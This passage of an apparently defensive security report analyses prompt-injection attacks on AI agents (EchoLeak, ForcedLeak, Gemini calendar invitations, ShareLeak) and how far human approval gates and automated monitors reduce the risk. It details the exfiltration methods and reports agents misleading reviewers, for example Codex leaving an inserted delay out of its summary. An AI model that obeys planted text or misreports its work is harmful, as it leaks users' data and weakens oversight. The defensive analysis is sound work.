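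The security company Aim Security found a way to exploit this in January 2025 and published it in June, after Microsoft had fixed it, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes the attack:

1. An outsider e-mails an employee. Microsoft's filter for prompt injection lets the message through, because it reads like instructions to the employee and never mentions AI.
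2. The e-mail sits in the mailbox until the employee asks Copilot about a topic it seems to cover.
3. Copilot retrieves the e-mail along with the employee's other material. Following its instructions, Copilot picks out the most sensitive information in the prompt and puts it into the web address of an image.
4. The employee's browser automatically tries to load the image, which sends the information to the attacker.

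The last step relied on two more weaknesses. Copilot normally removed links to outside sites but missed those written in a less common format. The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but one of those addresses belonged to a Teams service that would fetch other web pages on request.

The attacker also had to get Copilot to retrieve the e-mail. Search systems of this kind often represent each passage as a point in a mathematical space, where passages with similar meanings are close together, and pick the passages nearest to the question. An e-mail on one subject would match few questions, so Aim wrote a long e-mail with many sections, each under a different office topic, such as staff onboarding or leave, and repeated the instructions in every section. Ravia says Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics but gives no success rate.

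Aim calls the flaw "zero-click", and *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the attack, says it needed no user interaction. The employee didn't have to open the e-mail or click a link, but did have to ask Copilot something. EchoLeak is therefore a case of deferred reading, in which the employee starts the run and the search engine retrieves the planted text.

The e-mail could also include an instruction for Copilot not to mention it as a source, so the employee might not have learned about it afterwards. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and reports that, according to Microsoft, nobody had exploited it in a real attack.

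### A sales enquiry with questions of its own

Salesforce sells customer-tracking software, and its Agentforce product adds AI agents to it. The Web-to-Lead feature puts a form on a company's public website and turns each submission into a record of a possible customer, or *lead*. In July 2025 Noma, the company behind GitLost, reported an attack that began with this form. *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025) is a repost of Noma's account on a security forum.

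Noma put a short list of questions in the form's description field, which accepts up to 42,000 characters. They included how many leads the company had and what their e-mail addresses were. The last item was a request for an image whose web address would include the answer. Noma then posed as an employee and asked the agent to check this lead by name, answer the lead's questions and draft a reply. The agent looked up the addresses and added the image.

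Salesforce restricted where images could come from, but its list of trusted domains included one that had expired. Noma bought that domain for $5 and used it to collect the data.

The employee is more involved in ForcedLeak than in EchoLeak, because they name the record and tell the agent to answer the questions in it. ForcedLeak therefore has a human-mediated trigger, no matter how long the record has been in the system, and resembles assigning a stranger's issue to GitHub's Copilot. An employee who read the questions first might have been suspicious that a prospective customer was asking for everyone else's e-mail address. But the process didn't require anyone to read them, and much of the agent's purpose is to save the employee that work.

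Noma wrote the employee's request to suit the attack, so the test shows that the attack can work with a plausible request, but not how often staff would make one. Asking for a summary of the lead might not have worked.

The Hacker News (2025) reports that the flaw had a severity score of 9.4 and affected any organisation using Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on. Salesforce told Salesforce Ben that its patches stop Agentforce from sending output to untrusted addresses. Strangers' text can still reach the agent. Noma advised companies to search their existing leads for suspicious text, because the patches don't remove text already in the database.

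### Calendar invitations and a word of thanks

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked assistants built on Google's Gemini models, including the phone app and Google Assistant. In most of their tests, they sent the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. Depending on the victim's settings, the event can appear in the calendar before the victim responds to the invitation. When the victim asks about upcoming events, the assistant reads that title along with the titles of other events.

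Google had tried to limit what such text could do. In these assistants, a main model plans the work and gives tasks to smaller agents, such as one for the calendar and another for home devices. The smaller agents can't start each other, but the main model reads whatever the calendar agent returns, including event titles. The researchers wrote titles instructing it to wait until the user said something like "thanks" and then use a different agent. When the user thanked the assistant, the main model followed the instruction.

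The researchers used this method to open windows, switch on a boiler, stream video of the user over Zoom and send the titles of six meetings to an outside server. They used only their own accounts. They count 14 attack scenarios, but not all were separate demonstrations. The disinformation scenario relies on another researcher's earlier work, and the phishing and worm scenarios extend attacks they had already shown.

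The attacker can't choose when the assistant reads the invitation. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) adds that a calendar query can activate the planted text but isn't guaranteed to.

A user who looked at the calendar might have noticed the strange title, but people often ask an assistant so that they don't have to look. One of Google's settings adds an event to the calendar only after the user responds to the invitation. The user then has to decide about attending the meeting, but may not realise that this decision also affects what Gemini reads.

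### How the study assessed the risk

Nassi and colleagues adapted ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars, to rate each attack's impact and likelihood. They rated impact by the worst of the attack's financial, operational, safety and privacy effects. They rated likelihood by averaging six scores from 0 to 3, which covered the attacker's equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge of the target and preparation time, and how much the victim had to do.

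Most of the attacks needed a laptop, the skills of a computing graduate, the victim's e-mail address and less than a day's preparation. The victim only had to ask a routine question. Such attacks average 2.5 on the study's scale, just above the 2.4 that counts as "very likely". An attack that needed nothing from the victim would average 2.67, so needing the question lowers the score only slightly. That seems right, since many people ask about their calendar every day.

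The researchers rated ten of the 14 threats (71%, though they report 73%) as high, very high or critical. The critical ones included opening windows, streaming video and stealing e-mails.

They reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google responded with three main changes:

- The assistants ask for confirmation before more kinds of sensitive action, including those that control devices or involve several applications.
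- They are better at detecting and removing suspicious links.
- Classifiers try to filter out malicious instructions.

Google says it reran the original attacks, with many variations, to check these defences, but its statement in the paper gives no success rates. Google also calls the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had recorded the attacks on video.

Nassi and colleagues also estimated the risk that would remain if Google adopted their recommended defences, which only partly overlap with Google's changes. They assumed that an attacker would then need expertise in AI, a cluster of specialised processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and several months. On those assumptions, every threat fell to medium risk or lower.

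That result is fragile, because the new likelihood score averages 1.17 and anything from 1.2 upwards counts as at least "moderately likely". If an attacker could prepare in under a month, the average would rise to 1.33 and the worst threats would be rated high again. The researchers didn't test whether their defences would make preparation take a month or more. Microsoft's filter was a different kind of defence, but Aim got past it by rewording an e-mail.

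### Agents that start when a message arrives

Nassi and colleagues expected later attacks to target software that automatically runs a model on incoming data, such as Apple's software for summarising notifications as messages arrive. A model that only writes summaries can do limited harm, but some businesses also let a model look up customer records and send replies.

In the clearest test of such an agent, in 2025, the security company Zenity built a replica of a customer service agent used by the consulting firm McKinsey. McKinsey had built the original with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom agents. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* says McKinsey had set its agent to start on any incoming e-mail. Zenity e-mailed the replica a prompt injection. The replica replied with customer data from Salesforce, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt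 Injection* (2025).

The trigger is immediate. The reply also went straight to the sender, so the attack didn't need a hidden image or an expired domain. A sender who got nothing useful could reword the e-mail and try again at once, while the EchoLeak attacker had to wait for an employee's next suitable question.

Microsoft fixed the flaw within two months. In an account published by the Cloud Security Alliance, Zenity says the fix seemed to rely mainly on classifiers that block malicious prompts, and warns against assuming that other agents are now safe. Zenity also advises companies to limit who can trigger an agent, but a customer-service agent, like a public triage bot, has to serve strangers.

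In 2026 Capsule Security published a similar attack called ShareLeak. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) describes how text in a form on SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing files and internal sites, could override a Copilot Studio agent's instructions. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) says the input could trigger the agent's connected actions and send customer data to an attacker's e-mail address. This suggests that submitting the form was enough to start the run, so ShareLeak was probably an immediate trigger, though the evidence is less direct than in Zenity's test. The official description of the flaw, which stack.watch's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) reproduces, says the attacker didn't need to log in.

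Capsule also found a new flaw in Agentforce. Text in a public lead form could again make the agent reveal other leads' details, this time by e-mail. Salesforce's earlier patches had blocked output to untrusted web addresses, so they may have done little to stop data leaving by e-mail.

OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, says Microsoft and Salesforce both issued patches. Claw Times, relying partly on a VentureBeat report, says Microsoft's patch didn't fully stop data from leaking. It also says Salesforce now requires a person's confirmation by default before an agent acts by e-mail. The claim about Microsoft's patch would be serious if true, but a second-hand report is weak support for it.

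A support desk could be exposed to any of the three routes, depending on how the company sets up its agent. If the agent answers each new ticket automatically, the customer starts the run. If it waits for an employee to press a button on the ticket, the trigger is human-mediated. If the agent searches old tickets for similar problems, it may read text planted in one of them while helping someone else, much as OpenAI's deduplicator could.

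### Starting a run is different from reviewing its input

| Case | Who starts the run | What that person has seen | How long the text waits | What the run can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | An employee with an ordinary question | Perhaps none of the e-mail | Until a question matches it | Search that employee's mail, files and chats |
| ForcedLeak | An employee who asks about a lead | Perhaps only the lead's name | Until somebody deals with the lead | Look up customer records and draft e-mails |
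| Calendar invitation | A user who asks about events | Perhaps the title, if they have looked | Until the user asks, and often until they say thanks | Use the calendar, home devices and phone applications |
| Zenity's replica | The outsider | Their own e-mail | Almost no time | Read customer records and send e-mails |
| ShareLeak | Probably the outsider | Their own form entry | Probably almost no time | Read customer data and send e-mails |

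In the first three cases, a legitimate user starts the run, but that doesn't ensure that anyone reviews the input. To review it, a person needs to see the text the model will read, have some idea of what the run could do with it, and be able to stop the run. The employee in EchoLeak can't review the e-mail this way, because Copilot picks it only after they have asked their question. The other two users could have looked at the lead or the calendar first, but neither product required this before answering.

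These users affect how long the attacker has to wait, but they don't check the text or approve anything. Unlike careful review, frequent use of the assistant increases the risk, because each question gives it another chance to retrieve a hostile e-mail.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, like GitHub's Copilot Chat, has the permissions of the person using it, so an attacker can reach more data by e-mailing a finance director than by e-mailing a new recruit. *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, an eSecurity Planet article about a later flaw, advised companies to review what staff can access through each connected service.

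Copilot could instead make the employee a reviewer, by showing them each outside e-mail it was about to read and asking whether to continue. That would be tiresome for everyday questions, and employees might still approve an e-mail like Aim's, which was written to look like office guidance. Ravia's analysis points to a rule that software could enforce, which is that an e-mail from outside the company shouldn't be able to direct how the model uses internal information. Copilot could follow such a rule by keeping outside e-mails out of any answer that draws on internal files, but it would then be less useful for questions about customers.

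### Where the classification fits badly

Whether an attack counts as a human-mediated trigger or deferred reading can depend on how the user phrases a question. If a user asks Gemini about the whole week, the software collects the hostile invitation along with everything else, which makes it deferred reading. If they ask about their three o'clock meeting and that is the hostile one, they have picked it out, so the trigger is human-mediated. The user knows equally little about the planted text in both cases.

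The calendar attacks also involve a delay between reading and acting. Gemini reads the event title when the user asks about events but opens the window only when the user says thanks. The classification describes how the text reaches the model but gives little information about this delay. Defenders have to consider both moments, because a confirmation before the window opens can still stop the attack after Gemini has read the title.

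Sometimes a person completes the attack after the agent has finished. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) discusses an agent that could e-mail its own user without approval. A prompt injection could make the agent include an external image in such an e-mail, and the data leaked when the user opened the message. Opening it neither started the run nor approved its result, so this user doesn't fit any of the roles in the table.

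The classification works least well for an assistant that runs continuously. Suppose an assistant watches an employee's inbox all day and remembers what it has read. A stranger's e-mail on Monday triggers it immediately, because it reads e-mails as they arrive. If the e-mail tells the assistant to change the bank details on the next invoice, the harm may come on Thursday, when a genuine supplier writes. Restricting who may start the assistant does little to help, because the employee started it months ago.

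For such an assistant, it makes more sense to check each action against what the assistant has read so far. For example, the software could stop it from sending e-mails or changing payments once it has read a stranger's message. In a busy inbox, though, this block would probably take effect early in the day.

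## Does a human gate reduce the risk or move it?

A project can require a maintainer's approval before an agent starts. Whether this makes the project safer depends on how often the maintainer approves something hostile and what the agent can do afterwards.

### What a refusal prevents

If a maintainer refuses a run, no model reads the outsider's text, so the run can't leak a credential or produce a misleading review. The project also avoids paying for the run, which matters because flooding a pull request with text costs the project money even when the model doesn't comply. Isbarov and colleagues project that 100 such pull requests would cost between $32 and $111 in model charges and use 400 minutes of runner time.

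They also propose an attack in which an outsider keeps submitting material that the model's provider forbids until the provider suspends the project's key. They didn't test it, because they would have had to produce material that may be illegal. Restricting the agent's tools wouldn't help against either attack, since calling the model is enough to cause the harm.

A gate also makes repeated attempts less useful. As calculated earlier, an attack that works one time in ten has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. If a maintainer approves only one hostile issue in five, the chance falls to about 33%. It would probably fall further in practice, because a maintainer who recognises the first attempt can block the account.

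### What an approval leaves in place

Isbarov and colleagues point out in an appendix that approving a run doesn't restrict what the agent can do or remove malicious content from the contribution. An approved run is therefore as vulnerable as the unattended runs they attacked.

A newer GitHub gate has the same limit. Since July 2026, GitHub (2026) has held some workflow runs in public repositories that look malicious until someone with write access approves them through the website. The measure targets attackers who use stolen accounts to add credential-stealing workflows. If that person approves the run, the workflow continues normally.

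A gate can also encourage maintainers to give an agent more access. Tidebook's labeller runs on every new issue, so its maintainers gave it almost no access. They let the fixer write to the repository because a person has to start it. GitHub similarly lets approved workflows on Copilot's pull requests use secrets that it withholds from forks. In such cases, the gate reduces the number of hostile runs but increases the damage each one can do.

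### When more powerful runs cancel the benefit

The expected loss from one hostile issue, comment or pull request is:

**Expected loss = P(start) × P(reach | start) × P(comply | start and reach) × damage**

P means probability, and the vertical bar means "given that". Each term after the first assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

- *P(start)* is the chance that a run starts on the hostile item.
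- *P(reach | start)* is the chance that the hostile text reaches the model in a run that has started.
- *P(comply | start and reach)* is the chance that a model that has read the text follows it.
- *Damage* is the average loss when the model does follow it.

Suppose Tidebook has an agent with no gate. Every hostile issue starts a run and reaches the model. The model follows the issue's instructions one time in ten and does $1,000 of damage each time, so the expected loss is $100 per hostile issue. The maintainers then add a gate that lets through one hostile issue in five. The invented numbers below show how the result depends on what else changes.

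| Situation | Start | Reach | Comply | Damage | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | $1,000 | $100 |
| Gate, and the agent's powers stay the same | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | $1,000 | $20 |
| Gate, and approved runs can do five times the damage | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | $5,000 | $100 |
| Gate, and approved runs can do ten times the damage | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | $10,000 | $200 |
| Five times the damage, and a tired maintainer approves four in five | 0.8 | 1 | 0.1 | $5,000 | $400 |
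| Five times the damage, and the approved text is unusually persuasive | 0.2 | 1 | 0.3 | $5,000 | $300 |
| Gate, same powers, and a filter that removes half the hostile text | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | $1,000 | $10 |

The gate cuts the loss by 80% if the maintainers don't change the agent's powers, but doesn't reduce it at all if they let approved runs do five times as much damage. More generally, when the chances of reaching and persuading the model stay the same, a gate helps only if the share of hostile items it lets through, multiplied by the factor by which damage grows, is less than one.

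The row about persuasive text shows why the probabilities have to be conditional. A maintainer is more likely to refuse clumsy hostile issues, so the ones that get approved aren't a random sample. If text looks like a routine request to a person, a model may also treat it as routine, as in the GitLost attack. Hidden text could have the opposite effect, because a maintainer can easily miss it but a model might treat it as suspicious.

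The formula leaves out the delay a gate causes honest contributors and the loss from runs in which the model refuses. It also covers only one hostile item, so the total loss depends on how many an attacker sends.

Nobody has published a measurement of how much more damage approved runs can do in real projects, but the break-even point is a useful test for a maintainer who wants to give an agent write access because a person now starts it.

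### Defences that GitInject tested

Isbarov and colleagues tested several defences that leave the agent running automatically. They ran the nine of their attacks that arrive through pull requests, and used five harmless review tasks to measure how much each defence impaired ordinary reviews. These tasks included finding a real vulnerability, spotting a gap in the tests and noticing outdated documentation.

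| Defence | Attacks that still worked, out of 9 | Harmless tasks completed, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Don't leave GitHub's token on disk after checkout | 6 | 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 | 4 |
| Remove Markdown files from the checkout | 3 | 4 |
| Cheap combination of the three measures above | 2 | 4 |
| Accept only trusted authors | 0 | 4 |
| Cheap combination and trusted authors only | 0 | 3 |
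| Advisory-only permissions, so the agent can't merge anything | 9 | 4 |

Keeping the token off the disk takes a one-line change and had no downside in these tests. The researchers recommend it for every repository that uses GitHub's standard checkout step, including those without an AI agent. Restricting the tools stopped the thefts that needed a shell, but it also broke a harmless task that needed one.

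The author filter stopped all nine attacks because they came from outsiders, and it blocks every outsider's request without examining the content. This suits a project whose agent mainly handles requests from its own staff.

For projects that want automatic reviews of outside contributions, the researchers recommend the cheap combination of defenses. It did not stop two attacks, the flood of text and a pull request description that led the reviewer to overlook a flaw. Removing Markdown files also covers only the guidance files the researchers tested. Gemini CLI, for example, can load commands from another type of file, and vendors keep adding ways to configure their agents.

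Advisory-only permissions stopped none of the attacks. But the researchers scored each attack by its original goal, such as a leaked token or a misleading review, and neither requires the agent to merge anything. The restriction still prevents the agent from merging a bad change by itself. A person decides whether to merge it, perhaps after reading the review the attacker manipulated.

These counts come from a small set of chosen attacks, so they don't predict how often a typical attack would succeed. But they show that a project can greatly reduce its exposure without having a person approve every run.

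### How carefully people check

How much a gate helps depends heavily on how many hostile items people approve. Nobody has measured this well for maintainers approving workflow runs, but Anthropic has studied how programmers respond when Claude Code asks for permission to run a command.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of approval requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. Most of the commands were probably harmless, and a careful user would have approved them too, so these rates don't prove that people were careless.

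In a more informative, controlled experiment, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for what they were told was a coding study. At some point in each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which it never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

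The decline fits the idea that people stop reading when they get too many requests. But even early in a session, testers missed about five in six dangerous commands, so sending fewer requests wouldn't solve the whole problem.

There are reasons to be cautious about these results. Anthropic published them to support its decision to replace most permission requests with an automatic check. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose from a mistake. A maintainer who approves one run a week, after reading the issue, may be much more careful. But if a maintainer caught only 13.6% of hostile items, the gate's benefit would disappear once approved runs could do about 16% more damage than ungated ones.

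When Claude presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. This suggests that they pay more attention to a request that describes the whole task than to one more shell command. It doesn't show that they are good at spotting attacks, because many of the rejected plans may have been poor.

People also turn off gates that annoy them. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used a mode that skips permission requests or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands.

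Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring both to approve each command would have raised the total to 943, or by less than one percentage point. But in the AI Now Institute's test, Claude Code ran a malicious program with this check on. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

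Claude Code asks a person to decide if the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. In an unattended workflow, nobody is there to ask, so Claude Code stops the run instead.

### Checking the result after the run

A maintainer can also let the agent run, then review its work before it takes effect. By then the model has already read the outsider's text. The review can stop a bad change from being merged, but it can't recover a stolen key or the money spent on the run.

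In the formula, this review lowers the average damage. Suppose a successful attack on Tidebook causes $2,000 of damage during the run and another $3,000 if someone merges the agent's change. A reviewer who catches half the bad changes reduces the average damage from $5,000 to $3,500. To reduce it further, the project would have to limit what the agent can do during the run.

The reviewer may also rely on an account written by the agent the attacker misled. When NVIDIA's testers got Codex to add a delay to a program, Codex left the delay out of its summary. In GitInject's tests, the attacker got Claude to approve a flawed comparison that it would normally criticise. A maintainer who knows Claude usually catches such flaws might take the review as good evidence that the code was safe. Psychologists call the tendency to trust a machine's judgement too readily *automation bias*.

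Anthropic's automatic check receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations because a misled agent could make a dangerous action sound safe. It also withholds the output of the agent's tools, since that is where hostile text usually enters. When Anthropic included both, the check got worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

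A human reviewer can use the same approach by reading the changed files and the requested actions before reading the agent's summary. This takes longer, which is a drawback if the project adopted the agent to save time.

The check is unreliable even with the agent's explanations hidden from it, and missed 17% of a small set of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the branch's history. A maintainer's label can lead to the same error, because it starts the agent but doesn't specify which actions the maintainer has accepted.

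### What makes a gate effective

A human gate is most likely to reduce the expected loss if:

1. The person sees the raw text that the model will read, including any hidden parts.
2. The approval covers exactly what the run reads.
3. The person gets few enough requests to read each one properly.
4. The approved run has limited powers.

A person is more likely to refuse a hostile item if they see the raw text and have time to read it. Tying the approval to what the run reads prevents an outsider from changing the text afterwards. Limiting the run's powers reduces the damage when the person makes a mistake. This last measure is the most dependable because it works even if the person wasn't paying attention.

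These aims can conflict. The broadest approval Hossen considered covers the whole repository and has to be renewed after every commit. A maintainer who gets that many requests may stop reading them carefully.

Showing the raw text can also create too much work for maintainers. Few would closely read a pull request description that an attacker had filled to GitHub's length limit. A workflow could reject any text too long for a person to reasonably check, but it would then reject some genuine reports.

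### How GitHub Agentic Workflows compares

GitHub's kit for building agentic workflows does the most to limit what a run can do. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), the kit's designers assumed the agent would try to misuse whatever it could reach. They put the agent in a container without the keys for GitHub or the model. Separate programs hold those keys and pass on the agent's requests, and a firewall restricts which sites the agent can contact.

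The agent has only read access by default. It puts its proposed changes in a queue, and ordinary code checks them after the agent has finished. Workflow authors choose which kinds of change to allow and how many, for example, at most three pull requests per run. The code also removes secrets from the agent's output.

A second AI job then looks for leaked secrets and malicious code. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, this job has no permission to make changes and can only pass or fail the agent's work. GitHub's *Threat Detection* says the job also looks for prompt injection. By default it uses the same AI engine as the agent, and it receives the original prompt. If that prompt contains the outsider's issue, the same hostile text might mislead both models, a risk Anthropic's check tries to avoid. Projects can add conventional security scanners, which don't follow instructions in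 the text they examine.

Some risks remain even with these limits. GitHub warns that the program holding the model's key doesn't reliably distinguish the agent from other code in the same container. So a hijacked agent could probably still run up a bill, even though it couldn't read the key. GitHub Next also acknowledges that the integrity filter can't stop information from leaking between repositories. A workflow author who gives the agent access to private repositories can still make an attack like GitLost possible.

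The kit also helps keep the number of decisions manageable. GitHub Next's *Security Best Practices* says that only people with write access or higher can start a workflow by default. In public repositories, but not private ones, GitHub also turns on the integrity filter by default, so maintainers only have to check the outsiders' items they want to endorse for the agent.

GitHub's *Example*, a guide to automated maintenance, recommends limiting how often agents run so that people can keep up with the results. According to the guide, maintainers who found the default pace too fast usually slowed the agents down rather than switching them off.

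However, endorsing an item can be too easy. Projects can turn on an option that lets maintainers endorse an issue or comment with an emoji reaction, which by default can be either a thumbs-up or a heart. A maintainer who adds a heart to thank a newcomer could unintentionally make that person's text available to the agent. GitHub lets projects choose a different reaction, such as a rocket, and one that people rarely use for anything else would be safer.

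The kit does less to ensure that the person and the model see the same text. Before the agent starts, an *activation job* cleans the text of the issue or pull request that triggered the run. It disables HTML tags, removes control characters and blocks links to unapproved sites. It also locks the issue if the author has turned on issue locking.

A project can also require manual approval, but GitHub applies that requirement to the activation job, so the maintainer has to decide before the job has cleaned the text or locked the issue. An outsider might be able to edit the issue while the request is waiting, or just after the maintainer approves it. This is an inference from the order of the steps, not a demonstrated attack.

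GitHub could fix this by asking for approval after the activation job has cleaned the text, then giving the agent the version the maintainer saw. The approval would also have to cover any other issues the agent looks up during the run.
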